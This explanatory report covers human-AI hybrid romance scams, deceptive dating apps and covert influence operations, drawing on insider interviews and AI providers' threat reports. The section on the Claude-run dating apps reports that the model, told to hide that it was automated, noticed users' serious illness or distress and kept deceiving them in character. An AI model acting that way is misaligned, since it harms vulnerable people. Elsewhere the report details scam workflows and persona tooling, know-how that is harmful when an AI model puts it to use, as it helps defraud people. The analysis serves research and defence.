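# Human-AI hybrid operations in fraud and covert influence: how they work, what automation changes, and which defences hold up

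## What is a human-AI hybrid operation?

A human-AI hybrid operation is a deception in which people and AI models share the work of running false identities. Criminals use them to take money from people they meet online. Governments and their contractors use them to push political messages under invented names. Both practices are much older than AI, but since about 2024 language models have done a growing part of the writing.

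In a simplified, invented example, a man gets a text message that seems to come from a woman in her thirties who works in the beauty industry and to be meant for someone else. A language model wrote the greeting. When he answers, a junior operator keeps the conversation going for two months by pasting his messages into ChatGPT and sending the replies it drafts. Once he trusts the woman, a senior operator takes over her role and talks him through his first deposit on a fake investment site. The man thinks he has been talking to one person throughout. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) collected accounts of the main parts of this arrangement in interviews with 145 insiders of Southeast Asian scam operations, most of them survivors of trafficking.

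The woman in the example is a persona, a false identity that targets take for a real person. A persona has a name, pictures and a life story. An operator is anyone who writes, selects, edits or supervises what a persona says. The closer is the senior operator who comes in at the end to get the money. A handoff is the point where a conversation passes from a model to a person, or from one operator to another.

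### Four divisions of labour

In the lightest arrangement, which is very common, a person writes and a model polishes or translates. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI in late 2024 and 2025, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, with polishing and translation among the routine tasks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes similar use by "False Witness", a network probably based in Cambodia whose members posed as lawyers and offered to recover money that fraud victims had lost. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from their targets, sometimes asking for American English or a lawyer's style.

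A model can also draft messages for a person to choose and send. The operator pastes in the chat so far, gets a fitting reply, and sends it with or without changes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from the company that makes the Claude models, describes a case in which the person had very little to do. Gig workers for a network of deceptive dating apps were shown three suggested replies and tapped one.

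Under a takeover arrangement, the model converses and a person steps in at set points. In a scam that OpenAI named "Date Bait", paid advertisements led Indonesian men to a chatbot posing as the flirtatious receptionist of a dating service. The receptionist sent them on to Telegram, a messaging app, where human operators and automated replies carried the same character between them. A "mentor" then took over and pressed the men to pay for a series of "missions". (Here the closer appeared as a new character, so the target could at least see that something had changed.)

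Full automation, where a model runs everything and people only set goals, is the far end of the range. Gressel and colleagues had not heard of a fully automated scam, or of one that had automated the whole trust-building stage. A dating-app network reported by Anthropic came closer. Its personas, which ran on Claude, sent roughly 2.36 million messages without an operator in two weeks of April 2026, though real people still made the video calls. This case is consistent with the earlier finding, because a dating app that sells message credits is a different business from a scam that must persuade someone to hand over their savings.

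The first three arrangements count as hybrid operations. Full automation does not, because no person deals with the target, but an "automated" scam becomes hybrid as soon as a person joins a call or negotiates a payment. Translation counts, though it may seem minor, because the persona often depends on it. An operator who writes no English, for example, cannot pose as an American attorney for a month without help.

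In practice, these arrangements can be hard to tell apart. A worker who taps one of three suggested replies has chosen the message, but the model wrote it, and an operator handling many chats at once will tend to approve drafts with little scrutiny. One conversation can also move between several arrangements in a day. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), an investigation for the nonprofit research group C4ADS, examined software that workers in scam compounds used. One product, SCRM Champion, brought together accounts on 15 messaging and social platforms, offered AI-generated automatic replies and let one scammer pass a target to another. Tools like this come close to letting a manager choose, for each chat, whether a person or the model writes.

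### The stages of a long scam

The best-studied hybrid operation is the romance-baiting scam, in which scammers build intimacy with a target over weeks and then steer them into a fake investment. Police and journalists often call it "pig butchering", but Gressel and colleagues avoid the name because they consider it dehumanising. They divide the scam into three stages, called hook, line and sinker.

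In the hook, operators contact large numbers of people through "wrong number" texts or dating and social media profiles. Within the first few conversations they find out a target's age, job, city, family situation and investment experience. They drop people who have little money, reply rarely or stay suspicious, and move the promising ones to an encrypted app. In the line, they message the target daily for weeks or months, pretending to share the target's interests, confiding made-up secrets and hinting at the persona's financial success. In the sinker, the closer brings the target to a fraudulent platform, shows early gains and often allows a real withdrawal, then presses for larger sums. If the target then tries to take the money out, the operators demand invented fees or freeze the account.

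OpenAI uses a parallel scheme of ping (cold contact), zing (generating emotion) and sting (extracting money). These correspond to hook, line and sinker, though zing matches line only loosely. A line takes time by definition, whereas a zing can come in the first message, as when a text offers absurdly high pay for trivial work. OpenAI's terms therefore also cover quick frauds in which no relationship forms. The distinction matters for automation because most of the labour goes into a long line, so automating the writing would save the most there.

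### Scam compounds

A scam compound is a guarded site where many workers, some of them trafficked, run online fraud. Some compounds are purpose-built, with offices and dormitories, and others are converted casinos or apartment blocks. One compound can house several scam companies, each with its own managers, training and quotas. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Many of the workers are drawn in by fake job advertisements and held there by threats, violence and debt.

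Nobody has a good count of the workforce. The UN human rights office cites credible estimates of at least 300,000 people across Southeast Asia (UN Geneva, 2026), but it acknowledged that workforce data were hard to obtain (Scroll.in, *‘Wicked problem’*). The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026), citing a warning from the UN migration agency, gives 300,000 as the upper figure for Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos alone.

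The latest official estimate of losses, from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), is $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion in 2025 across East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand (Koroleva, 2026, *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*). UNODC (2024) had estimated $18 billion to $37 billion for 2023, but only for East and Southeast Asia, so the difference between the two estimates is not a growth rate. The human rights office cites annual revenue of around $64 billion for the industry worldwide. This is lower than the regional loss estimate for 2025, which suggests how rough all these numbers are. They also don't separate scams that used AI from scams that did not, so they measure the size of the industry that is adopting these tools, not how much the tools added.

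### Influence operations and the Breakout Scale

An influence operation is an effort to shape opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. Its personas may resemble those of a scam, but the operator wants agreement, silence or confusion instead of a payment. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one team, probably at a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. Its operators prompted ChatGPT in Chinese, posed as Americans from various backgrounds, and complained in short comments that data centres were raising household electricity bills. In another effort, they posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks, and urged a YouTuber to criticise the country.

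Researchers often grade such operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, published by the Brookings Institution in 2020, set out six categories:

| Category | How far the operation spreads |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
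| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

The scale is useful largely because it relies on evidence that outsiders can observe and check. OpenAI placed a second Chinese campaign, about tariffs and technology, in Category One because its posts stayed on one platform and mostly drew little or no response. But the scale suits operations that seek a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it misses those that work through individual relationships or by blending into a community. A persona that patiently befriends one official could achieve a lot and still sit in Category One. This gap is likely to grow because language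 models make long one-to-one conversations easier to sustain.

### What attackers need and what defenders can see

The attackers fall roughly into criminal syndicates, commercial firms that sell deception, and state bodies with their contractors. The syndicates and firms want money, while the state bodies and their contractors want political effect, which includes intimidating critics as well as persuading people. All of them need labour, language skills, accounts and a way to make a persona convincing. Fraudsters also need to turn a target's trust into money they can keep.

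Models ease these limits unevenly. They help most with labour and language, though even there the relief seems incomplete. Koroleva reports that UNODC found recruitment advertisements aimed at speakers of German, Polish, Dutch and several other European languages. Accounts still cost money, and platforms still ban them. Scammers told Gressel and colleagues that they bought identity documents for $70 to $100 to set up profiles. To prove they are real, operators need a face on a video call, which they supply with face-swapping software or a stand-in. Cashing out requires payment accounts, laundering and a closer with good judgement, and insiders consistently described this stage as too critical to leave to automation. Influence operators don't need to cash out, but they need an audience, and fluent text does not bring one. OpenAI found that some posts from a single AI-generated batch drew tens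 of thousands of views and others almost none, apparently because some of the posting accounts were more popular than others.

Who can monitor an attacker's use of an AI model depends on how the attacker gets access to it. A model provider is a company that offers access to a model and can set rules for its use and monitor it. People can use the model through the provider's chat window, and software can send it requests through an API. API requests usually include a system prompt, which is the standing instructions a developer gives the model before a conversation begins. A reseller sells access through its own accounts, which hides the real user from the provider. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it without a provider.

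Each defender therefore holds a different piece of the operation:

| Defender | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests to its own models and the accounts that send them | Work on other models, the user behind a reseller, whether a target paid |
| Social or dating platform | New accounts, advertisements, contact patterns, early messages | The conversation after it moves to an encrypted app |
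| Bank or crypto exchange | Payments, recipients, the customer's usual habits | The conversation that led to the payment |
| Police and regulators | Complaints, seized devices, the compounds themselves | Most frauds while they are still under way |
| Target | Every message from the persona | Who or what wrote it |

Even AI providers see only part of an operation. In Anthropic's dating-app case, the system prompt looked like one for an ordinary roleplay product, and no single exchange revealed the deception. OpenAI (2025) accordingly looks more at patterns in an actor's behaviour over time than at isolated requests. In "Date Bait", OpenAI could read the scammers' reports of taking thousands of dollars a day but could not check them. Providers also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic describes its own as notable and novel rather than typical, so their reports are much better evidence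 of what attackers can do than of how often they do it.

### The assumption behind many defences

Many defences assume that the other party is either a machine or a person with little time. Screening for automated behaviour or insisting on a live call makes sense against a machine that answers instantly, repeats itself, cannot appear on video and identifies itself as an AI when asked. A long, fluent and attentive correspondence is some evidence of good faith if the danger is a person who writes awkwardly in a foreign language and can't spend two months on a target who may turn out to have no money.

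In a hybrid team, a model writes patient, grammatical messages at any hour, while a person appears on video calls and decides what to do when a target hesitates. The team may therefore not resemble an operation run by a person or a model alone, and a check aimed at one of them can fail because the other can handle it.

This is plausible but needs testing, and it could be wrong or only partly right. Handoffs might leave traces, such as a shift in style or a forgotten detail, that a filter or an alert target could notice. Closers and video stand-ins are still people, so their time is scarce even if the model's is not, and wasting it might still hurt the operation. Some defences never relied on either picture. For example, a bank can delay a large first transfer to an unfamiliar account without knowing who wrote the messages.

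## How do scam compounds divide work between people and AI?

In the scam compounds that researchers know best, people run the scams and use a language model to help with the writing. Gressel and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence of this, from interviews with 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025.

### The interview study

Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 had more senior or specialised roles, such as team leader, compound manager, smuggler, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers found the insiders through NGOs, survivor networks and their own field contacts, and the victims through a Chinese peer-support group. They spoke only with people they could confirm were physically safe and mentally stable enough to take part. To protect participants, they made no recordings and worked from notes taken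 during and just after each conversation.

Two researchers then separately labelled the same subset of interviews by theme. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They discussed their differences and revised the themes until later interviews added nothing substantially new. A kappa that high means the two researchers understood the notes in much the same way, but it doesn't measure whether the interviewees were right.

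The sample also has gaps that Gressel and colleagues do not list among their limitations, which concern a separate experiment on trust. People who reach an NGO may have had different experiences from those who are still inside, or who went willingly and did well. Several interviewees may have worked at the same site. Low-level workers also see only part of the operation. One said they passed the account to another team once the relationship was fairly stable, and did not know how that team got the money. The study therefore has stronger evidence on the daily work of the hook and the line, which more than a hundred witnesses describe, than on the sinker, for which it depends on a few senior insiders.

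### Most of the staff write messages

The best staffing figures come from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. Survivors sketched its floor plans and HR staff confirmed the numbers. About 87% of the staff, roughly 260 people, worked on the hook and the line, writing to targets. The other 13%, roughly 40 people, were upper management. They handled strategy, money laundering and technical infrastructure as well as the sinker, so only some of them were closers.

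Gressel and colleagues sometimes write as if the 87% applied to scam labour in general, but data from one division can't support that. A company that bought in its technology or ran quicker frauds might have a different split. Messaging would probably still be most of the work, because many conversations fail for each one that makes money.

The work is organised much like a call centre. One insider described a company of about 100 people in teams of 12, where newcomers joined the "customer attracting" team after training. Playbooks and scripts let people with no experience start quickly. A Malaysian survivor recalled copying and pasting scripted dialogue, but also being trained extensively to give targets "emotional value" and to manipulate them using a personality test.

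The line stage can take weeks of work, so the screening that starts in the hook stage continues during it. Teams look for targets who have money and show signs of being easy to manipulate, such as loneliness. The worker collects this information, but the team decides whether to continue and labels the target accordingly.

Once a target trusts the persona, the worker has to hand the conversation over. Gressel and colleagues attribute this rule to all 145 insider accounts in their main text, while their codebook lists 127 that reported systematic handoffs. By either count, handoffs are normal practice. One worker said the manager took over the chat account once the target had agreed to invest, so the target would have seen the same name and picture as before.

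Nothing in this arrangement depends on AI, which probably helps explain why AI fitted in so easily. The companies already had scripts, a biography for each persona and a routine for passing a conversation between people with different writing styles, so a model could take over part of the writing without anyone redesigning the scam.

### What workers use AI for

In the 34 later interviews, every insider reported using ChatGPT daily. The researchers reported how common each use of AI was in broad bands instead of exact percentages. "Routine" uses came up in at least 75% of the 34 interviews, and "emerging" uses in under 35%.

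| Use of AI | How common | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic faces, voices and pictures | Routine | Brief face-swapped calls to "verify" a persona, matching pictures across platforms |
| Language tools | Routine | Translation, polishing tone, drafting replies from the chat history |
| Automation pilots | Emerging | Varied opening messages, shared collections of prompts, one worker running parallel chats |

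The language work follows a standard routine. After weeks of training, a worker connects to an AI model through a VPN, which 30 of the 34 mentioned. The worker pastes in a rough draft or the target's latest messages, asks for a particular style, such as an upper-class professional's, and copies the result back into the chat with the target. Workers used this routine to write to people in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. One who spoke no English preferred ChatGPT to Google Translate because ChatGPT could write in different emotional tones. Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government.

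Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) gives a separate account consistent with this. Okindo, a 26-year-old Kenyan, says a recruitment agency promised him work in Bangkok, but kidnappers took him from the airport to KK Park, a guarded compound in Myanmar. He worked in a large room with hundreds of other forced labourers, many of whom used the free version of ChatGPT to write to Americans.

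The pilots show where the work might go. Some companies had bots send the greetings and brought in a person when the target replied, which puts a handoff in the first minutes of the scam as well as near its end. Managers also collected prompts that had worked and shared them with everyone, so that new workers could use the methods of successful ones. Workers were already handling dozens of conversations at a time, but in the parallel-chat pilots a model generated one worker's replies to several targets at once. If this spread, it could change staffing more than translation has, because it reduces the number of workers needed per target. Interviewees described only small tests of it.

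None of the insiders reported that the whole scam process had been automated. They said the main barrier was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for API access.

### Why people keep the sinker

The insiders left the sinker to people mostly because of the risk. The stage is short, and one mistake can waste weeks of work on a target. The closer has to improvise, notice when the target is getting nervous and answer objections. This stage also involves running the fake investment platform, inventing its transactions and laundering the proceeds.

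Replacing every closer with a model would also save little labour, since at most 13% of the division in Myanmar worked on the sinker, and it would put all of the income at risk. The handoff also keeps captive workers away from the money, which may be another reason for it, though Gressel and colleagues don't give this reason.

However, the people who run the sinker may still use AI. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (February 2025) describes a network that appeared to be in Cambodia and whose operators mostly wrote in Chinese. They used ChatGPT to translate their messages into Japanese or English and the target's replies back into Chinese. They kept doing this while urging targets to transfer funds to a trading app, and later while inventing reasons to delay withdrawals. Even at that point, targets were reading a model's wording of what a person had decided to say. It seems best to take the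 insiders as saying that people make the decisions in the sinker, but don't necessarily do the writing.

Gressel and colleagues call full automation inevitable and expect falling prices to bring it about, but they also expect people to keep handling the final extraction of money from victims. These forecasts are hard to reconcile. Insiders' accounts give the second more support, but it depends on how syndicates weigh risk, and a syndicate might weigh it differently after seeing a competitor use a model successfully for that final step.

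### What the work looks like from OpenAI's side

OpenAI's cases are a useful check on the interviews because OpenAI has the actual requests, whereas interviewees rely on memory. But interviewees know what happened inside the compounds, while OpenAI often can't tell who was typing or what happened to the target.

In the February 2025 case, the operators commented on public posts from accounts with photographs of young women, at least some of them copied from real models or influencers. They targeted men who seemed to be over 40, often in medical professions, and frequently opened with a remark about golf. They gave ChatGPT long biographies of the persona, which typically said she dabbled in online investment, and sometimes asked for replies in the voice of a flirtatious young woman. Many attempts failed. Some targets called out the scam or told the operator to leave them alone, and some of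 the public posts got no response.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (October 2025) compares several networks. Most of the scammers' requests were for simple tasks such as translation, and most operations were adding AI to their existing methods. One network, probably in Cambodia, used ChatGPT more ambitiously. It had the model write biographies of invented investment experts and employees, then pasted in what appeared to be targets' messages and asked it to continue the conversation in character. The insiders described the same use of AI to draft replies.

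Another Cambodian network sent bulk text messages inviting Americans to join WhatsApp groups, and one message reached an OpenAI investigator. In the group, about half a dozen accounts were discussing investments, with one posing as an expert and the others as investors of varying experience and confidence. The scammers had written the entire conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block. When WhatsApp banned the groups, they used ChatGPT to write messages blaming the bans on false reports by a competitor. One person could write every voice in a group like this, whereas several workers can take turns playing one persona in a romance scam.

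OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 31, 2026) describes the most recent case. Following a lead from WhatsApp, OpenAI banned a network that was probably in or near Poipet, a Cambodian city on the Thai border. The network ran several kinds of fraud at once. Some operators used dating personas to lead targets into fake cryptocurrency or gold trading. Others offered invented winnings on gambling sites, or posed as police and demanded fines for serious crimes. The network also generated images of forged passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations.

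A worker who moves from romance scams to police impersonation needs a new vocabulary, new documents and a different tone, and a general-purpose model can supply all three. This probably makes switching between frauds easier, but OpenAI has seen scammers mix methods so routinely that AI is unlikely to be the main reason they switch.

The Poipet network also used ChatGPT to run the workplace. Users drafted internal announcements and kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions, disciplinary fines and loan repayments. They translated messages between staff and discussions about overstayed visas and recruitment bonuses. OpenAI had seen a milder version in its October 2025 cases, where a centre in Myanmar used the model to manage schedules and accounts and to assign desks and dormitory places. When managers and workers share no language, ChatGPT can interpret between them as well as between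 workers and targets.

OpenAI judged from the scammers' own messages that the Poipet network may have dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom reportedly lost thousands of dollars. It could not verify the losses, and three selected cases don't establish a trend. But both the cases and the interviews indicate that translation and reply drafting are the core of the work, which is probably the firmest finding about AI in the compounds.

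### Forced labour as part of the system

The debt records from Poipet cover the routine running of a compound. OpenAI also found advertisements for "chatter" jobs there that promised flights, meals, accommodation and work permits, and conversations that mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. It could not establish any individual's circumstances. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that companies charged inflated prices for basic amenities and billed one worker for "breathing seaside air". They said another worker's family paid $40,000 to get that worker out of Myanmar. They also said team leaders answered workers' questions but reported those who misbehaved to a "punishment team".

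The number of people forced to work in the compounds is uncertain. Fortune (2025) reported a UN estimate of as many as 120,000 people in Myanmar, while *Scam centers in southeast Asia are on the rise despite crackdowns* (Arab News, 2025) gave "at least 120,000" there and another 100,000 in Cambodia, so the two sources disagree on whether 120,000 is a maximum or a minimum. Thai officials have claimed that most workers on the border with Myanmar go there intentionally, and survivors from smaller compounds told reporters that Shwe Kokko, one of the largest hubs, attracts more willing recruits. A worker can also arrive willingly and then be unable to leave, and a simple count of "forced" and "voluntary" workers misses such cases.

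Coercion keeps labour cheap, so compounds have less reason to replace workers with models. Arab News describes working days of 12 to 16 hours, which give a compound some of the round-the-clock availability that a legitimate business might want from a chatbot. Traffickers also recruit whomever they can deceive or abduct, and these people may be bad at sales or at the target's language. ChatGPT partly makes up for this. Di Girolamo concludes that operators can now recruit regardless of language skills, but this seems too strong because UNODC was still finding advertisements for speakers of German, Polish and Dutch.

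Software can also help managers monitor captive workers, even when the workers chat in a language the managers don't read. KT Smart Translation, one of the tools that Di Girolamo examined, records conversations and can translate them into Chinese at any time. CloudSeven, from another supplier, took random screenshots of workers' screens, logged their hours and used AI to write reports on their behaviour. SCRM Champion, which also manages chats, advertised sentiment analysis that tracked changes in a target's mood, which could show a manager whether a worker was making progress. Software that helps a worker write to a target can therefore also help a manager decide whether to punish the worker. Di Girolamo infers this use from the products' features and from what is known about conditions in the compounds, and could not determine which AI models, if any, CloudSeven used to monitor screens.

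### The market for scam tools

Compounds buy much of their technology from outside. Di Girolamo traced KT and a larger group of products called the 007TG suite after interviews with scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. The sellers marketed these products as *chuhai* ("go overseas") software for Chinese businesses expanding abroad, and advertised heavily on Telegram.

KT lets users log in to their accounts on up to 14 platforms and translate messages without opening a separate ChatGPT window. The translation options are ChatGPT, Google Translate, DeepL and the Korean service Papago. KT also includes a roleplay chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Users can give it facts about a profession, which it stores and uses when suggesting replies. A worker who knows nothing about engineering could use it to pass for an engineer through a long conversation.

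Besides handling conversations, the 13 products in the 007TG suite let customers get virtual phone numbers and payment cards, hide their location and manage accounts in bulk. A 2024 job posting for a developer of SCRM Champion specified a system that would show whether anyone else in the same network had already contacted a target. Ordinary sales teams use such systems to avoid calling the same customer twice, and in a compound it would also prevent two personas from approaching one person. Fake investment platforms are also for sale, and a team leader told one survivor that a copy with its source code cost a little over $200.

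How much the sellers knew about their customers is less clear. Di Girolamo points to KT's hidden ownership, 007TG's use of a separate public-facing company, and features that help users conceal their identities. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but the software also has legitimate uses, as Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* acknowledges. The blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs found that scammers who bought these tools had taken in tens of millions of dollars. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, puts the figure at $75 million or more for four scam networks linked to 007TG, but cautions that nobody knows how much of that money the software helped to earn.

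007TG closed in December 2025, saying that hackers had compromised its servers. Web pages that had advertised it then directed visitors to another product, Haiwang SCRM, whose site the Chinese authorities seized late that year. Customers may not have lost much, as these tools are fairly easy to replace. The AI models inside them are replaceable too. CloudSeven's code could call on more than 20 models and model providers from the United States, France and China, so a customer cut off from one could switch to another. (The inclusion of Chinese models sits oddly with the managers' ban on them, but code that can call a model is no proof that any compound used it.)

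### People hired for their faces

The person who appears on a persona's video calls is often an ordinary worker. One insider's team, all men, posed as soldiers and made their video calls from a particular laptop with a program that swapped their faces. This let the whole team use the same persona with many targets. A Vietnamese woman described sitting at a similar machine that altered her features so she could pass as Chinese or Japanese.

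Other compounds hire specialists called "AI models", who are real people who take video calls while software adjusts their looks to match the persona. Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring "AI models" to seal the deal* explains that chat operators who work long shifts and suffer beatings may be in no state to charm anyone on video. Humanity Research Consultancy, a group that investigates trafficking, found a pitch from a 24-year-old from Uzbekistan who called herself Angel. She claimed four languages and a year's experience, and wanted $7,000 a month. Her asking price doesn't show what compounds pay, but it suggests that people who are convincing on live video are much scarcer than workers who can paste text.

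Face-swapping was routine among the 34 later interviewees, but Gressel and colleagues describe the video calls as rare and brief. A compound may therefore need only a few people to handle the calls for a large number of chats. If so, the person on the call probably didn't write the messages, and would have to learn from notes or colleagues what the persona has already told the target.

### Has automation gone further since the interviews?

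The interviews ended in 2025, and models have improved considerably since then. Later evidence shows compounds using AI in more parts of the operation, but it does not show that any compound has handed its conversations over to AI. Associated Press' *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026), published in June, reports that many security experts fear scams run entirely by AI agents will soon be common. In it, Ari Redbord of TRM Labs describes "moving towards a world" that might not need human scammers. In the Poipet case a month later, people were still involved, using ChatGPT for translation, personas and paperwork.

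The AP investigation shows how much one worker can now cover. Traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, from southern India, to a compound in Myanmar, where he used KT to impersonate a 28-year-old Singaporean called Ella. He was told to make each target fall in love within four days. He said he chatted with more than 100 people in a typical shift while supervisors patrolled with electric batons. Records he smuggled out showed some 50,000 targets in at least 17 countries in one month. That is more than 1,600 a day, so the great majority can have received little beyond an opening message. The four-day deadline is far shorter than the weeks or months that Gressel and colleagues describe, which may mean that some compounds now prefer to work quickly on many targets rather than spend longer on fewer.

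Recent construction suggests that syndicates still expect to need many workers, and it is perhaps better evidence than any single worker's account. Satellite images have shown at least 25 new scam compounds in Myanmar since a crackdown along the Thai border in the autumn of 2025. Syndicates would have little reason to build so much housing if they expected AI models to replace their workers soon. However, some of the new compounds may only replace ones the syndicates lost, and they could later house fewer workers.

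## What happens when AI holds most of the conversations?

Two operations that AI companies exposed in 2026 used models for far more of their conversations than the compounds did. In a network of dating apps, Claude ran thousands of personas with no operator behind them. In "Date Bait", a fake dating agency aimed at Indonesian men, a chatbot talked to targets first and people gradually took over. The two operations made money in different ways, which seems to explain much of where each still needed people.

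### A bot that wrote lines for scammers

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Telegram bot marketed for romance scams. It gave users access to several AI models and promoted Claude as the "high EQ model" for emotionally intelligent replies. Other models made the pictures. The bot's messages were mainly in Chinese, but it could write for targets in the United States, Japan and Korea.

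An independent researcher gave Anthropic its lead. Frank on Fraud's *SUPER-AI Scammers ChatGPT* (2025), that researcher's slides on the bot, reproduces requests that scammers typed into a Telegram channel, where the researcher could read them all. Users asked for compliments, face swaps, and a picture to support a story about being in hospital. One asked for an English translation of a Chinese message telling a man called Peter that the sender was worried about his blood pressure, admired his daughter and looked forward to going to the supermarket with him.

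According to the slides, the bot has over 81,000 members, while Anthropic counts over 10,000 monthly users, so most people who joined probably seldom used it. These figures count the bot's members and users, not the people targeted with it.

Here AI only worded the messages. The scammer still found the target, decided what the next message should achieve and copied the text into the chat. Anthropic calls the dating-app network a "cousin" of this service, though it doesn't claim that the same people ran both. The main difference in the apps was that, for most personas, nobody had to copy messages into the chat.

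### The dating apps, from first swipe to payment

A studio based in China used Claude to build the apps and to hold conversations on them. It ran more than 20 apps, under names such as LUMA, KIRA and HAVEN, and advertised the service as fully human. Anthropic tracks the studio as GTG-15001.

The first contact needed no operator. A user in the United States opened an app and swiped through a feed in which about three in four profiles were Claude personas. An image-editing model had produced their pictures. The studio's software also faked likes and profile visitors, presumably so that newcomers would feel noticed. Compounds put a lot of labour into finding people and picking out the promising ones, but here the targets had come to the app looking for company.

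After a match, Claude wrote and sent the persona's messages. The studio had instructed it to take each conversation through a fixed sequence of stages, never disclose that it was automated, and deflect requests for photos or video calls. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these personas, at least 25,000 people talking to them, and about 2.36 million messages.

The messages average about 94 per target, or nearly seven a day, and about 500 per persona, or 36 a day. Both averages are probably a little high because Anthropic's counts of people and personas are minimums. Anthropic doesn't report how widely the numbers varied. Many users may have left after a few lines while others wrote for hours, and one user may have been chatting with several personas at once.

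The individual conversations were not especially intense, since one person could easily send 36 messages a day under one name. But the whole network was sending about 117 messages a minute, day and night, which is more than any person could keep up.

Some users eventually wanted proof that their match was real, and the software tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot. To convince these users, the studio had recruited gig workers by invitation and mixed their profiles into the same feed. These workers took live video calls and followed users back on social media, which Claude could not do. If no worker was available, the system could play a pre-recorded video instead.

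According to Anthropic, the workers were there mainly to convince users that the app was authentic. A video call with one gig worker doesn't show that any other profile is real, but a user who has had such a call has some reason to believe the advertising and may then be less suspicious of other matches.

In such a scheme, a modest number of real people may be enough for most active users to meet one fairly soon. If a user matches at random with profiles from a feed that is one quarter human, the chance that at least one of *n* matches is a real person is 1 − 0.75ⁿ, which is 58% for three matches and 76% for five. Real matching isn't random, so these figures are only a rough guide.

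The workers' own chats were partly automated too. A small model from another company suggested replies for them to tap, and each tap blocked any reply that Claude was about to send automatically. This implies that Claude also sent messages from these real people's profiles, at least when the workers were slow or away. If so, "three AI personas to one real person" understates how much of the talking was automated.

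Workers earned money per message, per video call and per follow-back, and could cash out once they had earned a small amount. Paying per message rewards speed, and tapping the first acceptable suggestion is about the fastest way to reply. Workers therefore contributed their faces and social media accounts much more than their judgement about what to say.

Anthropic doesn't say why the studio used several companies' models. The small model also scored faces for attractiveness and moderated photos and voice recordings. Small models are generally cheap and quick, which suits suggestions that have to appear while a worker is looking at the screen. A stronger model matters more where nobody checks the message before it goes out. Because the work was split between them, each provider could see only part of the operation.

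The apps differ most from a romance-baiting scam in how they take payment. Matching and messaging used up a metered allowance, which users refilled by buying in-app coins. An in-app browser could also redirect payments to outside processors, and the studio could hide this feature while Apple and Google reviewed the apps. The operation had no closer because nobody had to talk users into a transfer, and a persona only had to keep them writing.

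Romance-baiting scammers spend money on every week of chat and hope to recover it in the sinker, the stage when they take the victim's money. These apps made money from the chat itself, so a long, aimless conversation was a success.

This way of earning money doesn't depend on AI. Women who used AmoLatina.com and related dating sites told ICIJ (2026), a consortium of investigative journalists, that smooth-talking users with attractive profiles, who used the sites for free, had kept them paying for each text, emoji and video message. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), a Chinese news report on the case, compares the apps to a scheme called *beng laotou* in Chinese slang, in which invented women keep men chatting and paying. The studio seems to have used AI to replace most of the chat staff in a familiar kind of business.

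Once AI had replaced the human operators, there was no person in the chats who could decide to stop when a user was in trouble. In a small number of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but kept replying in character, including when the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. A human operator would not necessarily have been kinder, since scam compounds deliberately target lonely people.

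How much users lost is unknown. The count of 25,000 covers people who chatted, and some of them may never have bought a coin. Revenue can't be estimated even roughly from the message totals without the price of coins or the size of the free allowance. 凤凰网科技 notes that Anthropic, the only source for the case, did not name the studio, give the victims' age or sex, or mention whether anyone had gone to the police.

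### Date Bait, from advert to "kill"

"Date Bait" sold no messages. It had to get men to send money, in growing amounts, for things that did not exist. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer behind it, very likely in Cambodia. (A few of the users were frank about their work. In asking ChatGPT for tax advice, they gave their occupation as "scammer".)

People started the process by having ChatGPT write promotional text for a high-end dating and escort service called "Klub Romantis", then paying social media platforms to show it to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. OpenAI judges that this targeting was a key driver of engagement, so the choice of audience was probably more important than the use of a model to write the text.

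The adverts linked to the chatbot, where a model worked alone. Acting as receptionist, it asked the visitor to choose from a menu of types of women and relationships, then gave him a tracking link to Telegram and a promotional code. A menu keeps a conversation short and predictable, which makes it fairly safe to automate, and a clumsy reply would lose the scammers little more than the cost of a click. The men who got to the end had also shown interest, so the staff on Telegram could spend their time on them.

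OpenAI doesn't say how the receptionist's Telegram messages were split between human operators and automated replies. The messages became more romantic and sexually explicit, and the receptionist then invited the man to join a dating platform called "LoveCode" or "SexAction". The platform displayed supposedly available women and a feed of AI-generated announcements congratulating invented customers on completing "missions" and winning prizes, so a hesitant newcomer saw what looked like many satisfied customers.

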